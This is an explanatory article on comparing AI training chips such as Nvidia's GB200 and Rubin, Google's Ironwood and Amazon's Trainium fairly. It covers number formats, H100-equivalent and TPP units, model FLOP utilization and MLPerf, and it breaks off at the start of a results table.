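# How to compare AI training chips fairly: performance, deployment dates and who can use them

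## What is an AI accelerator, and what must a comparison hold fixed?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Companies connect thousands of them to train large AI models and then to run those models for users. The leading examples are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps public data on AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025. People compare these chips to decide what to buy, to judge which company or country is ahead, and to write export rules. They often reach conflicting answers because they hold different things fixed.

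Google's Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, and the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems are a good test case for comparing accelerators. According to the ratings in Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and those the research firm SemiAnalysis lists for GB200, the Nvidia chip is about 8% faster with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Its rated speed doubles from 8 bits to 4, while Google Cloud lists no 4-bit rating for Ironwood. But Google's fastest links can join 9,216 Ironwoods, while Nvidia's join 72 GB200 chips, so the Google system has about 118 times the rated 8-bit speed. Ironwood also gives more rated 8-bit speed per dollar if it rents for less than 92% of the Nvidia chip's hourly price. Nvidia announced GB200 in 2024, while Google unveiled Ironwood in April 2025 and opened it to cloud customers that November (Marini, 2025, *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU*). Companies that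 wanted to own their hardware rather than rent it could buy from Nvidia much more easily than from Google.

### What the chip does during training

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers arranged in matrices. In each training step, the chips pass a batch of data through the network, measure the error in its output, work backward to find how much each weight contributed to that error, and adjust the weights slightly. Nearly all the arithmetic in this loop is matrix multiplication. Multiplying an *m* × *k* matrix by a *k* × *n* matrix takes about 2*mkn* operations, because each of the *mn* results needs *k* multiplications and about as many additions.

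A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Multiplying two square matrices with 8,192 rows each takes about 1.1 trillion FLOP. Google's Ironwood chip is rated at 2,307 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, so it needs at least 0.48 milliseconds to do this multiplication.

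The chip also has to fetch the numbers from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory inside the chip's package. HBM has a capacity and a bandwidth, the speed at which it can be read. Reading the two matrices and writing the result moves about 0.4 gigabytes, which takes 0.055 milliseconds at Ironwood's 7,380 gigabytes per second. The arithmetic takes nearly nine times as long, which is why buyers of training chips look at FLOP/s first. Memory still matters, and it has improved more slowly than computing speed. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took about four years to double.

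No single chip can hold a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, those weights take up 2.2 terabytes, which requires twelve Ironwood chips to hold. Training takes several times more memory because the chips must also store the adjustments to the weights and the recent history of those adjustments. Developers therefore split the work across many chips (Google used 6,144 for its PaLM model in 2022), which exchange intermediate results and weight adjustments at every step. When the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic, chips sit idle. For this reason among others, chips train below their rated speed, and Epoch AI's 2023 report put the share of that speed used in training at between 20% and 70%.

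### Reading a speed rating

A chip's speed depends on the number format. The usual formats in AI are BF16, FP8 and FP4, which store a number in 16, 8 and 4 bits. Fewer bits mean less precision, but also smaller circuits and less data to move. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed.

The rule holds only where the designer has built circuits for the smaller format. Google's TPU v6e, also called Trillium, is rated at 918 trillion FLOP/s at both 16 and 8 bits, while its successor, Ironwood, doubles from 2,307 trillion at 16 bits to 4,614 trillion at 8. Ironwood is therefore 2.5 times as fast as Trillium at 16 bits and 5 times as fast at 8, so the choice of format can make Google's progress look larger or smaller. A newer chip can also be slower in some formats. Nvidia's GB300 has the same 8-bit and 16-bit floating-point ratings as its predecessor, the GB200,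 and a dense 4-bit rating 50% higher. But Nvidia rates a rack of GB300s at only a thirtieth of the GB200 rack's speed for 8-bit integers, and it cut 64-bit arithmetic about as sharply. Scientific computing depends on the 64-bit format, which is why Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, warns against comparing a TPU system's 8-bit speed with a supercomputer's 64-bit speed.

Nvidia's ratings can also be *dense* or *sparse*. A dense rating counts every multiplication in a matrix, while a sparse rating assumes that two of every four weights are zero, so the chip can skip them and finish in half the time. Developers generally train with dense matrices, so the dense rating is the relevant one.

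A comparison must also define what counts as one chip. Nvidia advertises 20,000 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits for its GB200 "superchip", but that product contains two GPUs and an ordinary processor, and the figure assumes sparsity. Halving it to count one GPU, and again to remove the sparsity assumption, gives 5,000 trillion, which is comparable to Ironwood's 4,614 trillion. Without both adjustments, Nvidia's chip would appear to be more than four times as fast.

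Each package of Google's Ironwood holds two pieces of silicon, which Google's JAX programming software lists as two devices, so a developer who reports training on 2,000 devices may have used 1,000 chips. This report counts each package as one chip, but that is only a convention, and makers can count chips differently. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the new TPU 8i Max puts two chips on one package.

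### Two kinds of network

A *scale-up* network joins a limited group of chips with the fastest links available, so that they can work almost as one machine. Nvidia's version is NVLink and Google's is ICI (inter-chip interconnect). A *scale-out* network, usually Ethernet or InfiniBand, connects those groups across a data center but carries much less data per chip. A GB200 chip can send 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink within its rack, but only 50 through its scale-out adapter to other racks.

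The size of the scale-up group varies far more than the speed of the chips. The group has 8 chips in a standard H100 server, 72 in a GB200 rack and up to 9,216 in an Ironwood pod. The wiring also differs. Any GB200 chip can reach any other in its rack in one hop, while an Ironwood chip has direct links only to its neighbors in a three-dimensional grid, so messages to distant chips must pass through others.

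Bandwidth figures are easy to confuse because network engineers count in bits and memory engineers count in bytes, which are eight times larger. Google Cloud rates Ironwood's links at 1,200 gigabytes per second, and Marini correctly gives the same speed as 9.6 terabits per second. Data Center Dynamics printed 1.2 terabits per second, which is too low by a factor of eight.

### Training and inference

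Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026), an account of Amazon's newest hardware, describes its two phases. In *prefill*, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, using large matrix multiplications much like those of training. In *decode*, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it must read the model's weights again for each token.

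To produce one token for one user, the chip multiplies a single row of numbers by each weight matrix. With the 8,192-row matrix from before, Ironwood could finish the arithmetic in 0.06 microseconds, but reading the matrix from memory takes 18 microseconds, about 300 times as long. Operators serve many users together so that they share each read, but memory bandwidth still often limits decode, and extra FLOP/s do little to speed it up.

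Chip designers have started to build separate products for training and inference. In April 2026, Google announced the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, though *Our eighth generation TPUs* (Vahdat) stresses that either chip can do both. According to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), the 8t is about 25% faster at 4-bit arithmetic, while the 8i has about a third more memory capacity and bandwidth. Amazon's Trainium3SR pairs the Trainium3 with a second chip that keeps its memory on the silicon itself. Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combination, but this is a gain in inference speed and should not count in a ranking of training hardware.

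How much faster one chip is than another can depend heavily on the job. At 8 bits, a GB200 chip has 2.5 times the dense rating of the older H100, but for very large models Nvidia projects training 4 times as fast and inference 30 times as fast. Nvidia chose the conditions for these projections, and the inference figure assumes a strict limit on response time, but the difference between the two figures is still large enough to matter. The choice of job also affects growth estimates for the world's total stock of chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

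### The main chips and their makers

The years below are when the maker first named each product publicly. Customers often wait another year or more to get it. Amazon, for example, announced Trainium4 in December 2025 for launch in 2027.

| Chip | Maker | Year announced |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 2020 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 2022 |
| H200 | Nvidia | 2023 |
| GB200 | Nvidia | 2024 |
| GB300 | Nvidia | 2025 |
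| Vera Rubin | Nvidia | 2024 |
| TPU v4 | Google | 2021 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | Google | 2024 |
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | Google | 2025 |
| TPU 8t, 8i, 8tx and 8i Max | Google | 2026 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 2023 |
| Trainium3 | Amazon | 2024 |
| MI300X | AMD | 2023 |
| MI355X | AMD | 2024 |
| MI450 series | AMD | 2025 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 2025 (press reports from 2024) |
| Ascend 950 series | Huawei | 2025 |

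Nvidia and AMD sell to any paying customer that export law allows, and Huawei also sells its chips to other companies. Google and Amazon designed theirs mainly for their own data centers, where outsiders can rent them by the hour. These in-house chips also ship in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026.

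This difference in business model affects any comparison of cost. An in-house chip has no list price, only what the owner pays to have it made and what a tenant pays in rent. For its 2023 study, Epoch AI had to start from Google's rental rates and assume a 40% profit margin to get a figure comparable to Nvidia's. In-house design also gives the owner advantages that a tenant may not share. Google's model developers request features from the TPU engineers and train on the newest generation, so their results may not carry over to a customer with a different model.

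The distinction between the two groups is weakening. In November 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reported that TPUs had nearly 100 customers and that some could now install the chips in their own buildings. Amazon also plans to sell Trainium3 outright from late 2027, according to *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (TechSpot, 2026). Companies that design their own chips can still depend on Nvidia. Amazon's cloud division plans to install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years, its chief executive said in a speech reported in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026).

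### Three questions that need different comparisons

**Who designs the best chip?** This is an engineering question. A fair comparison uses chips from the same period, in the same number format and for the same job, and allows for how much silicon and power each one uses. Ironwood should be compared with GB200 or GB300, and the TPU 8t with Vera Rubin. Announced chips can count if their specifications are firm, so the comparison may include Trainium4 before anyone can use it.

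**What should a buyer choose today?** The buyer has a particular model to train within a budget and by a deadline, and wants the lowest cost for the finished job on hardware that a supplier will actually deliver, which rules out Trainium4. Existing software also matters a lot, because a slightly slower chip that runs the buyer's code unchanged can easily be the better purchase. Many developers write their models in PyTorch, and Gupta and Mugazambi note that Google's native support for it on TPUs was still in preview in April 2026.

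**Who can train the largest model this year?** The answer depends on chip quality and on how many working chips one developer can devote to a single run. The total computation in a training run is the number of chips, times the rated speed of each, times the share of that speed the run achieves, times its length in seconds. New designs add to a developer's stock gradually. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports from a company event that Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or 72,000 GPUs. These go to many customers, however. A developer with 100,000 older H100s has about twice the rated 8-bit speed of a rival with 20,000 newer GB200 chips, and can train the larger model if both use their hardware equally well.

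## How can chips of different generations be put on one performance scale?

Analysts who add up chips from different makers and years usually count only rated arithmetic speed, for which there are two main units. The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a chip's speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100. Total Processing Performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the number format used, so that a chip doesn't score higher just for using numbers with fewer bits. Up to Nvidia's GB200, the choice of number format made little difference to most comparisons. With Nvidia's newest chip, it can change the result by more than a factor of two.

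### The two formulas

The formula for H100e, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it, is:

H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion

Epoch AI divides each chip's 8-bit performance rating by the H100's. It chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and because people can picture a number of H100s more easily than a number of operations per second. The 8-bit rating may be for floating-point numbers (FP8) or integers (INT8). If a chip has no 8-bit rating, Epoch AI uses its rating for a larger number format.

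For TPP, an analyst works out this product for each format and keeps the highest result:

TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Chips of different generations can be compared by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits has a TPP of 16,000 at both precisions. US export rules set their thresholds in TPP, and Epoch AI uses it to compare chips' performance per dollar.

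DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference*, a guide from a company that rents out GPUs, lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the A100, Nvidia's chip from 2020, at 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second. That is 0.32 of the H100's 8-bit rating, so about three A100s equal one H100. The A100 cannot multiply 8-bit floating-point numbers, but its 16-bit rating of 312 trillion is also 0.32 of the H100's, so using the integer rating does not distort the result.

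Nvidia often publishes ratings for a whole rack of its newer chips, so these have to be converted to per-chip figures. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB300s at 720,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits with sparsity. Dividing by 72 gives 10,000 trillion per chip, and halving that to remove the sparsity bonus gives 5,000 trillion, or 2.53 H100e. The GB200 has the same 8-bit rating and so the same score. For Rubin, the GPU in the Vera Rubin systems now on sale, Nvidia gives a dense 8-bit rating of 17,500 trillion per chip, or 8.84 H100e.

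Google's Ironwood, at 4,614 trillion operations per second, equals 2.33 H100e. Amazon rates Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion, or 0.66 H100e. In its January 2026 shipment data, Epoch AI counted 125,000 Trainium2 chips as 84,250 H100e, or 0.674 each. That matches a speed of 1,334 trillion, exactly twice the chip's 16-bit rating. The 3% difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how many of these chips exist. Epoch AI first estimated 2.5 million Trainium2s, and Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million.

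The table gives dense ratings in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | BF16 | 8-bit | FP4 | H100e | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 624 (integer) | none | 0.32 | 4,992 |
| Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | none | 0.66 | 10,672 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 1.00 | 15,832 |
| Ironwood | 2,307 | 4,614 | none | 2.33 | 36,912 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.53 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 2.53 | 60,000 |
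| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 8.84 | 140,000 |

### How the number format changes the result

A GB200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at both 16 and 8 bits, but its 4-bit rating is 5 times the H100's 8-bit rating. Both multiples appear in comparisons of the two chips. The larger one assumes that a developer buys the new chip and also switches from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, and the switch accounts for a factor of about 2. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so it can store numbers in 4 bits but has to convert them to 8 before multiplying. For this reason, *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) lists the same speed for the H100 at 4 bits as at 8. The factor of 5 is therefore fair only for a job that will run at 4 bits on the GB200.

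The GB300 has the same H100e as the GB200 but 1.5 times the TPP, because TPP is based on the GB300's higher 4-bit rating. A developer who trains at 8 bits would gain no rated arithmetic speed from the GB300, so H100e is the better guide for that developer. TPP is better for someone who trains at 4 bits. The GB300 also costs more, so which chip looks like better value can depend on the unit used.

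Rubin's place on the scale depends heavily on the number format. Going from 16 bits to 8 usually doubles a chip's rated speed, but it multiplies Rubin's by 4.4. One Rubin equals 8.8 H100s at 8 bits but only 4.0 at 16. Its rating likewise drops from 3.5 times the GB200's at 8 bits to 1.6 times at 16, and from 3.8 times Ironwood's to 1.7. Epoch AI argues that the choice of format usually makes no difference, because speed tends to rise in proportion as the bits shrink. That rule was reasonable for chips on sale through 2025, apart from the GB300's 4-bit rating, but it fails badly for Rubin.

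The number format can reverse a ranking. At 16 bits, Google's Trillium is 38% faster than Trainium2 (918 trillion operations per second against 667). With 8-bit floating-point numbers, Trillium stays at 918 while Trainium2 reaches 1,299, so Trillium is 29% slower. With 8-bit integers, Trillium reaches 1,836 and leads again. Epoch AI counts each Trillium as 0.93 H100e, which matches the 8-bit integer rating. The 8-bit floating-point rating would give 0.46. Large models train mostly on floating-point numbers, so 0.93 overstates Trillium's performance in 8-bit training, although it is correct at 16 bits.

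### Common errors

Mixing sparse and dense ratings can make a faster system look slower. By dense ratings at 16 bits, Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack is 60% faster than its GB300 rack, at 288,000 trillion operations per second versus 180,000 trillion. But Nvidia's table for the GB300 rack gives sparse ratings unless a footnote marks an exception, while its table for the Rubin rack gives dense ratings for every training format. The GB300 table therefore lists 360,000 trillion, which can make the Rubin rack look 20% slower.

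The same mistake can also exaggerate a new chip's advantage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported that Rubin offers 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for inference, five times the GB200's speed. That compares Rubin's rating, which Nvidia's own page marks as sparse, with the GB200's dense rating of 10,000 trillion. The GB200's sparse rating is 20,000 trillion. Rubin is 2.5 times as fast by sparse ratings and 3.5 times as fast by dense ones. Halving a sparse rating doesn't always give the dense one. The GB300 rack's 4-bit rating is 1,440,000 trillion with sparsity and 1,080,000 trillion without, so halving would understate its dense speed by a third.

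Comparing chips that run at different number formats can exaggerate the newer chip's gain. Nvidia advertised a 30-fold gain in inference for the GB200 over the H200, although no single hardware specification had improved by anything close to that. Patel and Nishball found that the figure came partly from running the GB200 at 4 bits and the H200 at 8. Nvidia also ran the B200, a version of the new chip for ordinary servers, at 8 bits, although it has 4-bit circuits too. In addition, Nvidia split the model across 64 GPUs in the way that suited the H200 worst.

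**Counting dies as chips can double the total.** In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a slide that put shipments at 6 million GPUs from the Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. According to the slide's small print, each chip counted as two GPUs because each package holds two dies (pieces of silicon). Epoch AI therefore reads the figure as 3 million packages, and its own revenue-based model gives about 2.5 million. At 2.53 H100e each, 3 million packages make 7.6 million H100e. Multiplying 6 million by the same rating would give 15.2 million, and the extra 7.6 million would equal about half of all the AI computing power that Epoch AI had counted worldwide by January 2026. Counting dies is fine if the rating is also per die (about 1.26 H100e).

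Product names are not enough to compare chips' performance. Nvidia first called its Rubin rack NVL144, after the number of dies, but used NVL72 at the CES trade show in January 2026, as the supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood notes. One generation name can also cover chips of different speeds. Patel and Nishball list three Blackwell versions with 16-bit ratings of 1,750, 2,250 and 2,500 trillion operations per second, between 1.8 and 2.5 times the H100's rating. Epoch AI uses the highest rating for all of them because most customers buy the rack version, but this slightly overstates their total performance.

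### Why use peak speed at all?

Peak ratings are useful mainly because makers publish them for nearly every chip. Anyone can repeat the division, and the result does not depend on who ran a test or how well they tuned the software. Measured training speeds exist for far fewer combinations of chip and model. A common unit also tracks computing power much better than a count of chips does. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in units between the second and third quarters of 2026, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that their computing power doubled, to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips were faster.

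Public ratings are less reliable for Chinese chips. Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for its Ascend 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is about twice the 16-bit rating. Press and analyst reports on Cambricon's Siyuan 590 give 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, 345 trillion at 16 bits and a TPP of 4,493. The first two figures imply TPPs of 4,096 and 5,520, so the three figures cannot all be right.

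The most serious objection is that how quickly a chip trains a model depends on more than its arithmetic speed. Epoch AI calls H100e an "imperfect proxy" for real performance. Its work on prices lists factors that the peak rating omits: software support, model design, workload shape, rack and network layout, and the speed of memory and of the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* makes the same point about comparisons between countries and treats data transfer speed as a major part of performance.

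The H200 shows how much an H100-equivalent (H100e) score can leave out. It has the same arithmetic die as the H100, and both chips score exactly 1 H100e. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and can read it 43% faster, which can help a great deal when a model barely fits.

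Rubin has the opposite problem: its arithmetic has improved faster than its memory. It is 8.8 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits but reads memory only 5.7 times as fast. To run at full arithmetic speed, an H100 must perform about 590 operations for each byte it reads, and a Rubin about 910. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows at 8 bits takes roughly 2*n*/3 operations for each byte read or written, so the matrices need about 890 rows to reach full speed on an H100 and about 1,370 on a Rubin. Many matrices in a large model are bigger than that, so training can still use much of the extra speed, but operations on smaller matrices will gain less than the H100e figure suggests.

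Despite these gaps, a peak-based unit works well for adding up millions of chips or following growth over several years, because the differences between generations are large. It is much less reliable for choosing between two chips with similar scores. The GB200's 8% lead over Ironwood means little because the share of rated speed that developers reach in training varies by far more than that. Epoch AI has reached a similar view about inference, and in November 2026 it introduced a separate index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

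### Which format do developers train in?

The right rating depends on the format a developer uses for most of the arithmetic in training, which leading labs seldom publish. Epoch AI bases H100e on 8-bit ratings because it understands that major labs now widely use 8-bit formats for training as well as inference. It does not name the labs, so this is an informed judgment rather than a count of training runs. In one well-documented case, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its large V3 model with most matrix multiplications in FP8, while keeping some sensitive parts in more precise formats.

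Nvidia expects its customers to train at low precision. It labels Rubin's 8-bit and 4-bit dense ratings as training ratings. It also projects that Rubin can train a model with 10 trillion weights in a month using a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200 would need. Rubin's 16-bit rating is only 1.6 times the GB200's, so the projection is plausible only if most of the work runs at 8 or 4 bits.

The case for 4-bit training is newer. In 2025, Nvidia researchers reported that a model with 12 billion weights, trained mostly in a 4-bit format, performed about as well as the same model trained at 8 bits. The result is encouraging, but the model was roughly a hundredth the size of Amazon's Ergo. IFP estimated that if the United States allowed unlimited H200 exports to China, the American lead in computing power would shrink to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers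 adopt 4-bit arithmetic (FP4).

For now, 8-bit ratings are the best default for comparing large developers' total capacity. The 16-bit rating is better for a developer whose software trains in BF16, and for comparisons with older chips such as the A100 that lack 8-bit floating-point circuits. The 4-bit rating makes sense only if the developer has shown that a model of the relevant kind trains well in that format. In that case, a chip without 4-bit circuits should still keep its 8-bit rating, since 8-bit is its fastest format.

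Many runs mix formats, and then the slower part can take up a surprising share of the time. Suppose that 80% of the operations use 8 bits and the remaining 20% use 16. The average speed follows from adding up the time for each part:

Average speed = 1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 8-bit speed + 0.2 ÷ 16-bit speed)

At rated speeds, this gives 4,170 trillion operations per second for the GB200 and 10,450 trillion for Rubin. Rubin's advantage drops from 3.5 times to 2.5 because the fifth of the work done in 16-bit takes more than half of Rubin's time. A developer who knows the mix can do this calculation for any pair of chips, and the result will be more useful than either rating alone.

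### How fast is global capacity growing?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026. In 2023 it grew roughly 6 times a year, as developers rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI's older, widely quoted estimate of 3.3 times a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1) is a poor guide to the current pace because it covers a trend that started in 2022 and so includes that surge. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and a pause between Nvidia's chip generations could also explain the apparent slowdown.

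The cumulative total is less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published on January 8, 2026, put it at more than 15 million H100e. Epoch AI later estimated about 20 million, of which chip designers sold more than 10 million in 2025. The January data for Nvidia and Google stopped around the end of October, which probably explains much of the difference. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high as in 2025, they will add at least 25 million H100e and bring the total to about 45 million by the end of the year. This simple extrapolation counts all chips sold, including some that are not yet running and old ones that owners have retired.

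Nvidia's Rubin chips will soon make these totals harder to interpret. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, but it now ships at least 72,000 of the chips a month. Those 72,000 chips count as about 640,000 H100e under the standard 8-bit definition but equal only 290,000 H100s at 16 bits. A developer who still trains in BF16, a 16-bit format, would therefore get less than half of the increase in the global totals.

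## How much of the rated speed is reached in training?

Large training runs usually reach between 25% and 60% of the speed on a chip's specification sheet. The share varies with the chip and the model being trained, and better software can raise it. During 2024, new software alone made Nvidia's H100 more than 50% faster at training a model the size of GPT-3.

### Model FLOP utilization

The usual measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which Google researchers introduced in 2022 with their PaLM model. It is the share of a system's peak performance that goes into the arithmetic the model strictly requires:

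MFU = 6 × active weights × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip)

The 6 is the number of operations per active weight for each token. In the forward pass, the chip performs one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The backward pass takes four operations per weight, because the chip has to work out how the error depends on each weight and also on each layer's input. The formula counts only *active* weights because mixture-of-experts models divide many of their layers into separate blocks (experts) and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews, in *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026).

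Nvidia reports that a GB300 trains DeepSeek-V3 at 6,338 tokens per second. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and training takes about six operations per parameter, so the chip performs about 1,407 trillion operations per second, or 28% of its dense 8-bit rating of 5,000 trillion. Nvidia counts 1,648 trillion for the same run, or 33%, so the counting method can change the result by five percentage points. The difference probably comes mostly from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones, because the six-operation estimate leaves out those comparisons.

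The choice of rating can make a much bigger difference, so an MFU figure is of little use unless it states the format. By the simple formula, the same run has an MFU of 56% against the GB300's 16-bit rating and 9% against its 4-bit rating. Nvidia's engineers describe moving attention and the output layer to 8 bits, which suggests that most of the arithmetic now runs in that format, so the fair range is 28% to 33%.

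MFU also excludes work that the model doesn't strictly need. Chips that run short of memory often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, and MFU doesn't count the second calculation. Google's PaLM run performed arithmetic at 57.8% of the rated speed, but its MFU was 46.2%.

### Where the rest goes

**Memory.** Large matrix multiplications can run close to the rated speed, but the many small steps between them, such as rescaling a layer's output, perform few operations for each number they read. During these steps, the arithmetic circuits spend most of the time waiting for memory. Engineers reduce the loss by *fusing* steps, so that the chip finishes several of them before writing anything back to memory. Nvidia combined fusing with a change that lets the GPU work through a whole training step without waiting for instructions from the server's ordinary processor. Together,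 the two changes sped up training by more than 8% for DeepSeek-V3 and by 93% for the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B.

**Communication.** In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts for one token may be on different chips, so the system must send tokens to those chips and collect the results at every layer that has experts. The chips can keep computing during these transfers, but only if the software schedules both well. Nvidia gained another 8% on DeepSeek-V3 by improving that overlap.

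**Idle pipeline stages.** Developers often put a large model's first layers on one group of chips, the next layers on a second group, and so on, and pass each batch along in pieces. The last group has nothing to do until the first piece arrives, and the first group finishes early. With *p* stages and *m* pieces, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for this share of the time:

Idle share = (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1)

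With 8 stages and 64 pieces, chips are idle for 10% of the time. If the developer doubles the number of chips by adding a second pipeline but keeps the batch the same size, each pipeline gets 32 pieces and the idle share rises to 18%. Adding chips to a fixed job therefore tends to lower MFU. Stages that take unequal time add to the loss. Nvidia gained 4% on DeepSeek-V3 by balancing them to within 1%.

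**Failures and restarts.** MFU usually covers only the time when training is under way. When a chip or cable fails, the whole job stops, goes back to its last saved copy and repeats the steps since then. Meta's paper on Llama 3 reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, or about one every three hours, although the run made progress more than 90% of the time. Engineers call the productive share of time *goodput*. A run with an MFU of 45% and a goodput of 90% reaches 40.5% of the chips' rated speed overall.

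### A year of software on the H100

The best public record of how software changes MFU comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells cost and industry models to institutional clients. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) ran a GPT-3 model with 175 billion weights on 128 H100s, using versions of Nvidia's training software from January to December 2024. The test used four copies of the model, each spread over 32 chips in eight pipeline stages of four chips. Each step processed 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens.

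| Format | MFU, January 2024 | MFU, December 2024 | Speed per chip, January | Speed per chip, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 34% | 54% | 336 | 534 |
| 8-bit | 29.5% | 39.5% | 584 | 782 |

The speeds, in trillions of operations per second, are the MFU figures multiplied by the H100's dense ratings. The article reports throughput gains of 57% for 16-bit and 34% for 8-bit, which match the table apart from rounding. Patel and Nishball credit Nvidia's engineers, who wrote faster fused routines for matrix multiplication and reduced the number of processing cores each chip devotes to communication.

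The table also shows why the choice of number format matters. Moving from 16 bits to 8 doubles the H100's rated speed, but it increased the real speed of this job by 74% in January 2024 and by only 46% in December. The gain shrank because the 16-bit software had improved more. A scale based on 8-bit ratings would not have shown that change.

The figures are close to the best that an H100 can do. Patel and Nishball used Nvidia's own test scripts on Nvidia's own cluster, and Nvidia intends the results as a reference that cloud companies should try to match. Some have fallen short with the same chip. SemiAnalysis had earlier found that Google Cloud's older H100 servers had an MFU about 10% below average on a model of roughly 70 billion weights, and 15% to 20% below average on a mixture-of-experts model.

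The GPT-3 test was also small. The study's "over 2,000 H100 GPUs" refers to separate tests with Meta's Llama 3 models. For the version with 405 billion weights, MFU stayed at about 54% in 16-bit and 43% in 8-bit as the system grew from 576 to 2,304 chips. For the 70-billion version in 8-bit, MFU fell from 38.1% on 64 chips to 35.5% on 2,048. (The article reports this as a 10% drop, but its figures give 7%.) Meta's own run of the 405-billion version reached 41% in 16-bit on about 16,000 H100s, and 38% in a later phase with much longer sequences, which required more communication. Two likely reasons for the gap between 41% and 54% are that Meta's run was much larger and used earlier software.

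Gains from software shrink as a chip matures. Patel and Nishball found that the H100's performance on the smallest Llama 3 model improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025. By then, customers had been installing H100s in large numbers for almost two years. Newer chips are still improving quickly. The GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second in three months of 2026, raising its MFU from 26% to 33% by Nvidia's count. A test in a chip's first year can therefore understate the speed it will eventually reach, even without hardware faults like those that held back early GB200 systems.

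### How MLPerf Training works

MFU measures how well a system uses its chips, but not whether the model learned anything. MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. An entrant who lowers numerical precision to run faster gains nothing if the model then needs many more steps to reach the target.

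In the main contest, the Closed division, entrants must train the same model on the same data and may adjust only certain settings, such as the batch size and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). They can choose the number format and how to divide the model among the chips, and they can rewrite the low-level code. The Open division allows different models and methods, so its results are much harder to compare.

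MLCommons published round v6.0 on June 16, 2026. Systems with Nvidia chips had the fastest time on all seven tests:

| Test | Chips | Minutes |
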